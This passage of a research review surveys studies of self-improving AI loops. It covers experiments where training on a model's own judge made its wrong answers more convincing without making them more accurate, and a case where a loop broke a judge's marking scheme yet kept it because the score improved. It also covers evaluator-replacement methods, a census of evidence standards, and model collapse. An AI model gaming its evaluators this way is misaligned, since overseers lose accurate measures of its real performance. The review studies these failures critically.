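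Zhou found that training had changed the answers themselves rather than making the judge more lenient. Judge and writer were the same model, so Zhou had the original, untrained judge grade the answers to 128 of the questions. This judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter than before and clearly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

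In a control run, Zhou kept the data and the training method but rewarded answers that matched the known solution. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and true accuracy changed by less than 1 percentage point, and accuracy rose by 3 points. When the judge's verdicts were the reward, acceptance rose by 14 points and accuracy did not change. The inflated score therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval. However, even perfect feedback raised accuracy by only 3 points, so this brief training could not have taught the model much mathematics under either reward. The experiment is strong evidence that a judge's score can rise without real improvement, but weak evidence that self-judging can never raise accuracy.

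Zhou's error rates also show that the judge was almost useless as a filter after training. Before training, about 28% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 21% of all answers. After training, the figures were about 21% and 20%.

### Why other judges made the same mistake

A judge from another developer might have caught these errors, so Zhou had several other models grade the same answers. The panel in the last row accepted an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accepted it. The margin is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, so a judge that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones has a margin of zero.

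| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | Margin, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% → 91% | 31 → 6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 48% → 57% | 27 → 8 points |
| Gemma-3-12B (Google) | 76% → 92% | 21 → 5 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 38 → 17 points |
| Panel of three | 44% → 55% | 31 → 9 points |

These figures come from the run with the weakest effect. Across all three runs, the panel accepted 65% of wrong answers after training. Every judge became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, although only one of them, Qwen3-4B, had taken part in the training.

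Zhou argues that all these judges score how plausible a finished answer looks, because they have no solution to compare it with. An answer that looks right to one model tends to look right to the others. In this run, 55% of the wrong answers were accepted by all three panel members, compared with the 47% expected if their errors had been independent. Shared errors therefore made the panel worse, but most of its failure came from each member accepting most wrong answers.

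Using the panel as the reward during training did not change accuracy. The model learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the panel accepted 73% of its wrong answers, up from 41%. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in that training, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%.

### Why accurate models are less exposed

Zhou calls the judge's acceptance rate minus true accuracy the judge-truth gap. It measures how far the judge overstates performance, whereas the generation-verification gap measures how much the judge's filtering helps. The judge-truth gap follows from the judge's false-positive rate and its false-negative rate, which is the share of right answers it rejects. Every accepted answer is either right or wrong, so

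acceptance rate = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate.

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

judge-truth gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate.

In the run shown in the table, the false-positive rate after training was 0.906 and the false-negative rate was about 0.035. With accuracy at 0.20, the gap is

0.80 × 0.906 − 0.20 × 0.035 = 0.718.

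The average gap that Zhou measured over three runs was slightly larger, at 0.735. If the same judge graded a model with an accuracy of 0.84, the gap would be

0.16 × 0.906 − 0.84 × 0.035 = 0.116.

The judge is equally unreliable in both cases, but the more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers for it to accept. The judge can overstate performance by at most 1 − accuracy, which happens if it accepts every answer. Zhou tested this in a single run with reasoning turned on, using a related set of problems. Accuracy began at 0.836, which put the limit at about 0.16. After training, the judge accepted 54% of wrong answers but overstated performance by only 0.086.

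A small gap is only partly reassuring, because wrong answers in that run still passed more than half the time. Low accuracy is also normal on the problems a self-improvement loop is meant to help with, since a model that already solves nearly all of them has little to gain.

Another of Zhou's experiments involved no training and did not suppress reasoning. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, then picked the one it rated highest, which was checked with hidden tests. Selection alone was enough to inflate the judge's score. Increasing the number of programs it could choose from, from one to 16, widened the judge-truth gap from 0.20 to 0.588, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 0.27 to 0.29.

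The wording of the judge's instructions also affected its scores. When choosing from the same set of programs, Llama-3.1-8B understated the quality of those it chose by 0.106 with a strict prompt and overstated it by 0.722 with a lenient one.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject the candidate answer if it was unsure. The judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and counted the candidate as accepted only if they matched. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2%, although the judge could still see the candidate.

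A judge that solves each problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot be higher than its own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solves about 93% of them alone, so the limit is about 0.07. The measured rate was even lower because two solvers that are both wrong often give different answers.

Zhou used a version of this judge to provide the reward in training, without ever showing it the candidate answer. Over three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This kept wrong answers from inflating the score, but the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same.

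This remedy worked so well partly because of how Zhou set up the experiment. The writer could not reason at length and was right about 20% of the time, while essentially the same model, as a judge, solved 93% of the problems. The judge would not have such an advantage in a real loop at the limit of a model's ability. In the coding experiment, where the judge lacked this advantage, answering first reduced the judge-truth gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 0.378 to 0.227, but raised it for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge from 0.588 to 0.637, because most of that model's own solutions were wrong. The remedy also needs a final answer that a program can compare, which essays and research plans don't have.

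The models Zhou used had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current systems, and the main experiment covered only school mathematics. The effect also varied between runs. With Google's Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge, the score became inflated in three of five runs and stayed flat in the other two.

### Replacing the evaluator during the search

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for tasks the judge cannot simply solve. Its system, RQGM, lets the evaluator improve during the search but ties every replacement evaluator to external labels. The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do too.

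The system combines the search method of the Huxley-Gödel Machine with the editable programs of Hyperagents. It also adds to each program an evaluator that the meta agent can rewrite.

1. The system freezes one evaluator, which grades all the task agents for a stretch of the search.
2. Meanwhile the search produces rival evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of labelled cases. For a paper reviewer, these are papers with known decisions to accept or reject. For a proof grader, they are proofs with human grades.
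3. At a checkpoint, a rival replaces the frozen evaluator only if it does better on the labelled cases. In a tie, the old one stays.
4. After a replacement, the system erases the scores that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps those that did not, such as the results of software tests, and grades old agents again only when the search returns to them.

Erasing the old scores keeps comparisons fair. If a lenient reviewer accepted 90% of one agent's papers and a stricter reviewer accepted 60% of another's, the figures would not show which agent writes better papers. When Iacob and colleagues tested a version that kept the old scores, the search repeatedly returned to the same agents. Each checkpoint comes after about twice as many evaluations as the one before, to limit the amount of regrading.

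The comparison in step 3 uses a cautious estimate of accuracy that penalizes small samples. An evaluator that is right on 80 of 100 labelled cases scores about 0.73, while one that is right on 8 of 10 scores about 0.53. A new evaluator therefore cannot win the comparison through luck on a few cases alone.

### How far a bad replacement can set the loop back

The estimates can still be wrong, and Iacob and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Let Q be an evaluator's true score on the full labelled set, and suppose every estimate is within η (eta) of Q. If the system chooses the evaluator with the highest estimate, then

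Q(chosen) ≥ Q(best) − 2η.

The chosen evaluator's true score is at most η below its estimate, and its estimate is at least as high as that of the evaluator with the highest true score. The best evaluator's estimate is at most η below its own true score. The chosen evaluator's true score is therefore at most 2η below the best evaluator's true score.

For example, with η = 0.03, the best evaluator might have a true score of 0.80 but an estimate of 0.77. A weaker one with a true score of 0.74 could also have an estimate of 0.77 and be chosen instead. This loss of 0.06, or 2η, is the largest possible. Because the old evaluator is always among the candidates, its replacement cannot be more than 2η worse than it either. If the system tests every candidate on the whole labelled set, η is zero and every replacement is a real improvement on that set.

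The guarantee applies to one replacement at a time, so several small losses could add up. It also covers only the labelled cases, so an evaluator could get better at judging old papers written by people while getting worse at judging the new papers the loop produces.

### What the Red Queen Gödel Machine achieved

Iacob and colleagues compared RQGM with a version of the same search in which the evaluator stays fixed. They tested both on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks. Both versions used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and could run the benchmark's tests, but RQGM also had a code reviewer that evolved along with the coder. RQGM's best coder solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for the fixed version, a difference of only two tasks. RQGM also used more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to find its best coder, about 587 million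 compared with 429 million.

It is also unclear whether the reviewer's verdicts produced the gain. RQGM replaced its reviewer 11 times, but the winning coder appeared after only three replacements. All but the last of the replacement reviewers accepted between 82% and 100% of patches that failed the tests, so their verdicts contained almost no information. The last accepted 21% of failing patches, but only 35% of passing ones. Work on the reviewer may have helped the coder in another way, since most of the successful edits changed code that the two shared.

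The results for scientific papers look larger. A panel of four model reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by RQGM's best writer and 21.8% of those by the writer from the fixed version. Finding RQGM's best writer took about five times as much computing, but with roughly equal computing, RQGM's acceptance rate was still 38.8%. One of the four reviewers came from RQGM. Without it, the gap is similar, with average acceptance rates of 43.7% for RQGM and 25.7% for the fixed version.

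No human expert graded the papers, however, and the reviewers disagreed widely. One accepted 5% of the best writer's papers and another accepted 86%. Given Zhou's experiment, agreement among model judges that one set of papers is better should count as only limited evidence that it is. The choice of judges also mattered for mathematical proofs. RQGM's best prover scored 4.33 out of 7 on average, and a human-designed system scored 4.07. Excluding the grader that had evolved alongside the prover changed these averages to 4.03 and 4.08, which eliminated the prover's advantage.

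A separate comparison supports changing the evaluator. When Iacob and colleagues kept the same paper reviewer throughout the search, it ended up accepting all 75 papers used to compare writers, although people had accepted only half of the papers in the labelled set. When they replaced the reviewer during the search, the final reviewer did better on the labelled set and the writer still had room to improve.

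The fixed version's best reviewer also favoured machine-written papers, accepting them at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. RQGM counters this bias by saving the machine-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarding later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of machine-written papers and 32% of human ones. It agreed with the human decisions on 80% of held-out papers, compared with 88% for the fixed version's best reviewer. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, which nobody checked.

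### What the evaluator still needs from outside

A loop can improve much of how its evaluator works. In the DeepSWE run, one evolved reviewer wrote a checklist from the task description before seeing the patch, much as Zhou's judge wrote its own answer first. The final reviewer applied each patch to a copy of the code. RQGM's proof grader developed a marking scheme with separate rules for minor gaps and fatal errors. People did not write these procedures, but the labelled cases determined which survived.

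Other recent systems divide the work in a similar way. *JET* (2026) describes a loop that rewrites a judge program until the judge's scores match known outcomes. After a final check on a separate set of cases, the judge stays fixed while it guides the search for better agents. *VeriFine* (2026) alternates between improving a judge and improving a model that reasons about driving. Over three rounds, the driving model's score from a fixed evaluator with reference answers rose from 60.56 to 71.61, and the final judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.82.

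*J-Zero* (2026) appears to be an exception. It jointly trains a model that sets problems, a model that solves them and a judge, without outside data or human feedback during the loop. The gains lasted longer than when the judge was frozen. But the judge began as a ready-made reward model. Such models usually learn from human preferences, so it probably inherited outside judgments from its earlier training. The experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters.

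Outside labels can fail too if the loop can match them more closely without judging anything. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop that rewrote the instructions of a judge of code quality to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the entire marking scheme with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained any ratings, so the surrounding software filled in a 3 out of 5 every time. A constant 3 was closer to the reference scores on average than the judge's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the loop kept the broken version as an improvement.

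Wahi's remedy is to let fixed, mechanical checks overrule any model judge, for example by rejecting a change that breaks the output format. These checks can confirm that a judge has produced a rating, but not that the rating is sensible. Wahi also reports that repeatedly rewriting the marking scheme stopped helping, while a rule about the order of the judge's output did help. These results come from one developer's systems and small test sets, and a model supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 code collections.

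The loop therefore still needs a source of correct verdicts that it cannot rewrite, and those verdicts must cover the kind of work it now produces. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that good labels keep an evaluator accurate but also confine it to the distinctions those labels contain. A set of old conference decisions may be little help in judging papers unlike any in the set. In VeriFine, according to the survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), human experts settle disagreements about the judge's ratings when the driving model stops improving. This works only as long as the experts can tell which answers are right.

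## What 114 published studies of self-improvement tested

With a trustworthy evaluator, researchers can tell whether a self-improvement loop's final system is better than its first. That alone does not show that the loop would succeed again or that it became better at making improvements. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) counts how many published studies of such loops tested what they claimed.

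### How the census worked

Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched the preprint server arXiv for titles and abstracts containing "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. They found 173 records submitted up to 17 October 2026, 106 of them since 1 September. They kept a paper if it ran a loop that retained changes to an AI system, evaluated the result and claimed an improvement. They excluded surveys, position papers and pure theory, but did not exclude loops that failed. Of the 114 remaining studies, 90 call their own system recursively self-improving, and the other 24 mention the idea only as motivation. The counts below are for the 90 unless stated otherwise.

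The census records 30 items for each study, such as which score the loop used to choose changes, whether the final test played any part in that choice, and how many times the researchers ran the loop. It draws on full texts because papers often describe such details only in an appendix. The earlier survey of 1,250 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu sorted them by keywords in titles and abstracts.

### Five different claims

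Studies of self-improvement make several claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Studies reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better than the first | An audit of both systems on tasks that played no part in selection, with a grader independent of the loop's judge | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Gains accumulate over the rounds | The same audit at several points in the run | 27 of the 45 that claim it (60%) |
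| Gains repeat | At least two full runs from the same start, each with an audit | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| The improver gets better | An earlier and a later improver applied to the same system with the same budget, then an audit | 4 of the 26 that claim it (15%) |
| The improver's gains compound | Repeated comparisons of this kind in which the advantage grows | Not counted |

The 54 studies in the top row used separate tasks, but were counted whether or not their graders were independent. By a looser standard, 81 of 90 studies tested their system on something beyond the development tasks. Of the 27 that meet only the looser standard, 14 also used the test tasks for some selection, such as picking the best version to report. Five held out only part of the main result, and eight did not explain how the test tasks related to the loop.

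None of the claims guarantees another. A loop can reliably end with a better system even if some rounds make it worse. A loop whose improver never changes can satisfy the claims in the top three rows, and many useful systems work this way.

### How worthless changes can look like progress

Suppose an agent would solve half of all tasks in the long run, and 99 proposed replacements are exactly as good. A loop scores the agent on 50 tasks, then scores the replacements and accepts each one that beats the best score so far.

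The first replacement has a 1 in 2 chance of scoring higher than the original. The second must have the highest of three scores, a 1 in 3 chance, and the last must have the highest of 100. The expected number of accepted changes is therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 = 4.2.

Nearly half of these come from the first nine proposals, so the run would seem to progress quickly at first and more slowly later, as a real one might.

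The apparent gain depends on how noisy the scores are. With 50 tasks and a true pass rate of 0.5, the standard deviation of a score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.0707,

or 7.07 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which gives

7.07 × 2.51 = 17.7 points.

The loop's measured score would rise from about 50% to 68%, but on fresh tasks the final agent would still score 50% on average. The figure of 4.2 accepted changes is correct only if no two scores are equal. Ties are common with only 50 tasks, and the loop does not accept them, so the expected number is closer to 3, though the apparent gain hardly changes.

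The calculation also assumes that luck affects each score independently. In real loops, all candidates usually face the same tasks and share much of their code, so they tend to pass and fail together. This makes false improvements less likely, and if luck affected every candidate identically, the loop would accept no false improvements. But an improver that learns which tasks failed can tailor its next proposal to those tasks, which can inflate the score further. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore treat the calculation as a reference point, not a limit on the error in real loops.

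The number of accepted changes is weak evidence of improvement. For example, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a loop that rewrites a research agent's code. Its main run accepted seven of 99 proposals, and two further runs accepted two and four. If all three runs were equally long, their average of 4.3 is close to what worthless proposals would produce. The better evidence is that the final agent beat the original on four outside benchmarks that were not used for selection.

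Another system, Athanor, also provides direct evidence of lucky selection. Researchers evaluated 23 of its winning candidates again, and for 19 of them the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. Researchers can also measure the effect by running a loop with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help, but only 17 of the 90 studies report such a control.

### Demanding stronger evidence for each change

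A self-improvement loop can reduce false gains by accepting a change only when luck is an unlikely explanation for the result. Ordinary corrections for repeated testing are not enough if the loop keeps reusing a benchmark, because each result influences which candidates come next. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a method in which the improver receives only the decision to accept or reject each change, without any scores. REUSE divides a small allowance for error among all the comparisons that any sequence of these decisions could lead to.

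Sun and colleagues tested REUSE in loops that improved a program for classifying types of forest cover. Over 200 rounds, up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by other methods were not real improvements. REUSE accepted no false improvements, and its final systems performed within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives.

The evaluation sets in that experiment contained thousands of examples, and REUSE would be much harder to use with 50 tasks. Suppose a loop tests eight candidates per round and allows a 5% chance of accepting any false improvement in the whole run. By round 10, after two accepted changes, the allowed chance of a false improvement in each comparison is about 2 in a billion. Suppose a candidate then solves every task the current system solves, plus 20 that it fails. If the two were equally good, this would happen by luck about one time in a million, which is above the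 allowed chance, so REUSE would reject the candidate.

### When the audit shares the judge's bias

Fresh tasks correct for luck, but they do not correct for a bias that the audit's grader shares with the loop's judge. Let b be the amount by which the judge overrates a system, for example because it likes confident answers. Let λ (lambda) be the degree to which the audit's grader shares this bias, with 0 for not at all and 1 for fully. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that, if the grader's other errors average out,

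expected audited gain = expected true gain + λ × expected increase in b.

Suppose a loop makes answers more convincing but no more accurate, so that b rises by 20 points. If λ is 0.8, the audit will show a 16-point gain when the true gain is zero. Adding test tasks will not remove this error, because it is not random. If λ were 0, the audit would show no gain.

Using a judge from another developer does not guarantee a low λ. In Zhou's self-play experiment, models from Meta and Google accepted many of the same wrong answers. Estimating λ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as a program that checks the answer or a panel of experts with a known level of agreement. Open-ended tasks often have no such reference. Of the 25 studies that included them, one used only human raters for its audit, four used only model judges, 15 combined several kinds of grader, and five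 had no audit.

### Why a single run cannot show that the improver got better

Even a perfect audit of the final system does not show why it improved, because in a recursive loop the improver and the system it works on change together. Suppose an early improver raises system A's score from 0 to 10%, and a later improver raises system B's from 0 to 80%. The two improvers could still be equally good. System B may have scored zero only because it wrote its answers in the wrong format, which either improver could have fixed. The equal starting scores would not reveal this difference between the systems.

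A slowdown can also be misread. As a system approaches a perfect score, each round has less left to gain, so progress can slow even while the improver is getting better.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that repeating the run does not solve the problem if the system's state always determines which improver works on it. Each state is then seen with only one improver, so the results are equally consistent with the improver making a large difference or none.

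### The swap test

A swap test compares an earlier improver with a later one on the same system. Researchers give each improver a copy of the system and the same budget, then audit the results.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that generates training data, edits its own harness and retrains its base model, a 35-billion-parameter member of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. A higher-level agent rewrites the procedure that decides which of these steps to take and how. After one round of improvement, Tan and colleagues made two copies of the system, then improved one with the original procedure and the other with the rewritten one. The original procedure raised the average score on four coding, science and mathematics benchmarks by 4.9 points, and the rewritten procedure raised it by 7.2. The rewritten procedure's advantage ranged from 1.6 to 3.3 points across the benchmarks.

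This is good evidence that the rewritten improver was better at that starting point. It does not show that rewriting the improver justified the budget it used, because Tan and colleagues accounted for that budget separately. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds that the new improver must also produce a gain, not just do better than the old one. Otherwise, an improver that made a system 1 point worse would pass if its predecessor made it 3 points worse. MetaRSI meets this condition.

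Three other studies that claim to have produced a better improver included a matched swap test. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), a program that improves other programs also rewrites itself. The rewritten version did better than the original with GPT-4, but not with the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. Sivia, a system that learns to draw, did better with its learned procedure for updating skills than with its initial one. In MASS, model judges rated the later model as the better optimizer, but the loop's results on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed about the same.

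A swap test can also be inconclusive. Srikanth and colleagues gave an AIDE² agent and a human-designed agent the same starting agent to improve, with three runs each. The final scores were 0.780 and 0.782. They could not tell which agent was the better improver and considered further runs too expensive. The study is not among the 26 because they did not claim an improver gain.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng found a relevant comparison in 23 of the 26 studies, and it favoured the proposed method in 22. But three of the 23 used the same starting point without reporting that the budgets matched. Seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one over a whole run, as the Darwin Gödel Machine study did. This can show that changing the improver helps overall, but the two loops soon work on different systems. Nine made other comparisons, such as freezing the evaluator. The transfer experiment in *Hyperagents*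 also falls short of a strict swap test, because the evolved meta agent brought its own task agent with it.

### Errors in the census

The figures depend on coding that was often wrong. An AI assistant read the papers and proposed every code. A person then coded a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the assistant's answers. The two disagreed on 177 of 900 codes, and a third reader, who did not know which answers came from whom, sided with the person on 174 of them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng corrected the sample and clarified their rules, but most of the codes for the other 85 studies are still AI-assisted and were never checked individually.

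These errors probably make the field look better than it is. Among the 22 studies in the corrected sample that call their system recursively self-improving, 45% used test tasks that played no part in selection, compared with 60% in the full census, and 14% audited repeated runs, compared with 22%. The sample is too small for precise rates, but it supports the finding that repeated runs are less common than separate test tasks.

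The swap-test count is more reliable because a second coder independently reviewed all the studies that claimed a better improver. The two coders agreed on the type of comparison in 81% of the cases they both reviewed. But the count covers only 26 studies, so the 95% interval around 15% runs from 6% to 34%. The search missed work that does not use the phrase "recursive self-improvement". A control counted as absent if the paper did not mention it, even if the researchers had run it.

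### What weak evidence for compounding means

Chen, Zhu and Zheng did not count tests of compounding, but the five-round MetaRSI experiment comes close to one. The total gain was 26.2 points with updates to the improver and 20.7 without them, and the difference widened every round. But the gain per round fell from 7.2 points in round 2 to 1.4 in round 5 with the updates, and from 4.9 to 0.7 without them. The advantage from the updates in a single round therefore shrank from 2.3 points to 0.7.

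This does not look like compounding, but it does not rule it out. After the second round the two loops were improving different systems, so the later rounds were not swap tests. The loop with updates had already gained more, which may have left it less to improve, so its improver could have kept getting better even as its gains shrank.

The same caution applies to the 22 studies that claimed a better improver without running a matched swap test, whose claims may still be true. The low count shows what researchers measured, and many had practical reasons to measure less, since running a whole loop even once can be expensive. Of the 90 studies, 66 report only one run or do not give a number. Evidence against compounding would have to come from repeated swap tests on systems that still had room to improve, with enough runs to detect any growing advantage.

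## Models trained on generated data

A self-improvement loop can also stall because its output becomes less varied. In Song and colleagues' experiments, a model's answers grew more alike as it repeatedly trained on the ones it had rated highly. The effect is easiest to study when a model learns from text that an earlier model wrote, with no judge or test in between. Such training can lead to a decline that researchers call model collapse.

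### What the models lost first

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, took OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta, and trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next model. That model generated the next dataset, and so on up to generation 9. They ran the experiment five times.

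Each generation was tested on real articles for perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Training on real articles reduced OPT-125m's perplexity from 115 to 34. Models trained only on generated text did worse by 20 to 28 points. In a second version, each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original articles, and performance declined only slightly.

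Rare content disappeared first. Over the generations, the models' output clustered around text the first model was likely to produce. Errors also built up, so later models wrote some text that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare content early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

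Generating the text with beam search may have made the loss worse. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so it tends to leave out unusual ones before any training.

### Why rare things disappear

Random sampling is enough to cause collapse, even if every model learns its data perfectly. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a fair die rolled ten times. There is a 16% chance that no 2 comes up, and a 73% chance that at least one of the six numbers is missing. If someone then reweights the die to match those ten rolls, a missing number gets a probability of zero and can never return. Repeated rounds of rolling and reweighting eliminate more numbers until the die always lands on the same one.

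Generated text can lose rare facts in the same way. If a fact appears in one sentence out of 1,000 on average, a sample of 1,000 generated sentences will omit it about 37% of the time.

A bell curve has no list of outcomes to lose, but it gets narrower. Suppose each generation draws 100 samples from the last curve and fits a new curve to their mean and variance. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is on average (100 − 1)/100, or 0.99, times the variance of the curve they came from. After 100 generations, the expected variance is

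0.99^100 = 0.37,

or 37% of the original. After 500 generations it is less than 1%. Larger samples slow the process. With 1,000 samples per generation, about 90% of the variance would remain after 100 generations.

Statisticians can remove this bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance. The expected variance then stays constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the curve still collapses, because random errors multiply from one generation to the next. An estimate 20% too high followed by one 20% too low gives 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, a net loss. With the corrected formula and 100 samples, the median run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations, while a few runs with very wide curves keep the average at its original level. With the uncorrected formula, the median run keeps about 13%.

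### Adding data instead of replacing it

In these examples, each generation's training data replaces the previous generation's. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers are more likely to add generated data to the data they already have. They pointed out that Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

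Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a set of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new set as large as the original. In one version of the experiment, the new stories replaced the old ones, and the error on test stories rose with every round. In the other, the next model trained on the original stories and everything generated since, and the error stayed level or fell. The larger amount of data did not fully explain the difference, because models trained on an equally large set of only generated stories still got worse, though more slowly.

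They also proved a limit on the error for linear regression, a much simpler model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. In each round, the previous model produces new predictions with random noise added, and the next model learns from the accumulated data. After n rounds, the expected test error is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, d is the number of inputs and T is the number of examples per round. The first factor is the error of the first model, which learned only from real data. The noise from round 10 affects only a tenth of the data in that round, so it adds only a hundredth as much to the squared error. The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If new data replaces old, the sum becomes 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, and the error grows without limit.

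This table shows the test error as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Training data in each round | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest generated data only | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Newest generated data only, but n times as much in round n | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Original data and all generated data | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

*Context Collapse* (2026) later strengthened the result for linear regression. Its proofs allow the inputs to change between rounds and cover individual runs as well as the average. With probability 1, the error grows without limit if new data replaces the old, and collapse does not happen if all data is kept.

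Models can lose variety even when their error is bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on photographs of faces. When generated images replaced the originals, the models eventually produced a single face. When the originals stayed in the data alongside the generated ones, the faces still differed in major traits such as gender, but details like glasses seemed to disappear. The test error also rose slowly.

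Part of the disagreement over model collapse is about what the term means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it for error that grows without limit, and they found at least four meanings in the literature. Another definition is that a model has collapsed when more data no longer improves it. Zhang and colleagues cite a result by Dohmatob and others that even a tiny share of generated data can cause this. Sustained self-improvement requires avoiding both kinds of collapse.

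### A proof that self-improvement must fail without fresh data

Zenil (2026) goes much further, arguing that a model learning from its own output cannot improve indefinitely and will instead lose variety and drift away from reality. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (earlier titled *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*) presents theorems for a model with no fresh data and one whose share of fresh data falls towards zero.

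The argument about drift follows the gap between the average of the model's output and the average of the real data. In each round, the model trains on a mixture of fresh real data, with share f, and its own latest output. If the gap is g, then

new gap = (1 − f) × g + random error.

Every round of training adds a new error, and fresh data pulls the model back towards the truth. If a tenth of the data is fresh, the average squared gap between the model and the truth levels off at about 5.3 times what a single round's error would produce. If 1% is fresh, it levels off at about 50 times. With no fresh data, it grows by the same amount every round, without limit. It also grows without limit, but more slowly, if the share of fresh data keeps falling towards zero while the errors stay the same size.

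Training several models on one another's output does not avoid the problem. Zenil argues that such a group will settle on a shared picture of the world that reflects the models' initial biases. The group may lose variety more slowly than a single model, but it has no more access to the real data.

Zenil assumes that the share of fresh data falls to zero because an autonomous system, as in Good's intelligence explosion, would eventually have to rely mostly on its own output. But such a system could still get 1% of its data from fresh sources indefinitely. The theorem about a vanishing share would not apply to it.

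The drift result also does not apply to a developer who keeps old data. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a bell curve fitted to a growing pool of samples that are not labeled as real or generated. For each round, they multiply the real share of the new batch by the batch's share of the whole pool. They prove that the fitted curve converges to the true one if, and only if, the sum of these products over all rounds grows without limit. Any fixed share of real data meets this condition, and so does a share that falls slowly enough. With batches of equal size, a share of 1/ln(t + 2) in round t is slow enough, but 1/√t falls too fast. Even with no new real data, the expected squared error in the mean never exceeds twice its initial value.

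Any fixed share of fresh data is enough for convergence in theory, but convergence can be extremely slow if the share is small. As long as less than half of each new batch is generated, halving the squared error in the mean takes about twice as much data, the same as with real data alone. If 90% is generated, it takes 32 times as much, and if 99% is generated, about 10^15 times as much. In Turgeman and Tirer's example with 90% generated data, the error rises by 25% before it falls.

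Turgeman and Tirer found a similar pattern when they trained an image generator on small photographs. Its images became better than those from the first round whenever some of the new data was real, but the improvement eventually stopped if a large share was generated. Without new real data, the images never improved.

Current training does not seem to meet Zenil's assumption, because developers keep older data and text collected from the web still includes new human writing. However, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes human data as increasingly scarce and expert labelling as increasingly expensive. If the share of fresh data fell, learning would slow long before that share reached zero.

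Zenil also makes a broader argument based on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that processing a dataset cannot add information about whatever produced it. For example, a model cannot learn the result of an experiment nobody has run by rereading its own text. But a system can become more capable without new information about the world. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, yet a program still has to do a lot of computing to find it. Zenil accepts that the theoretical limits are less decisive for systems with finite resources, and makes a partial exception for some newer systems from leading developers on the grounds that they combine language models with symbolic computation.

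### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Many self-improvement loops check generated data before training on it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program compares each answer with a known solution or runs submitted code against tests. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. The model still learns from its own output, but the checker adds information about which attempts are right.

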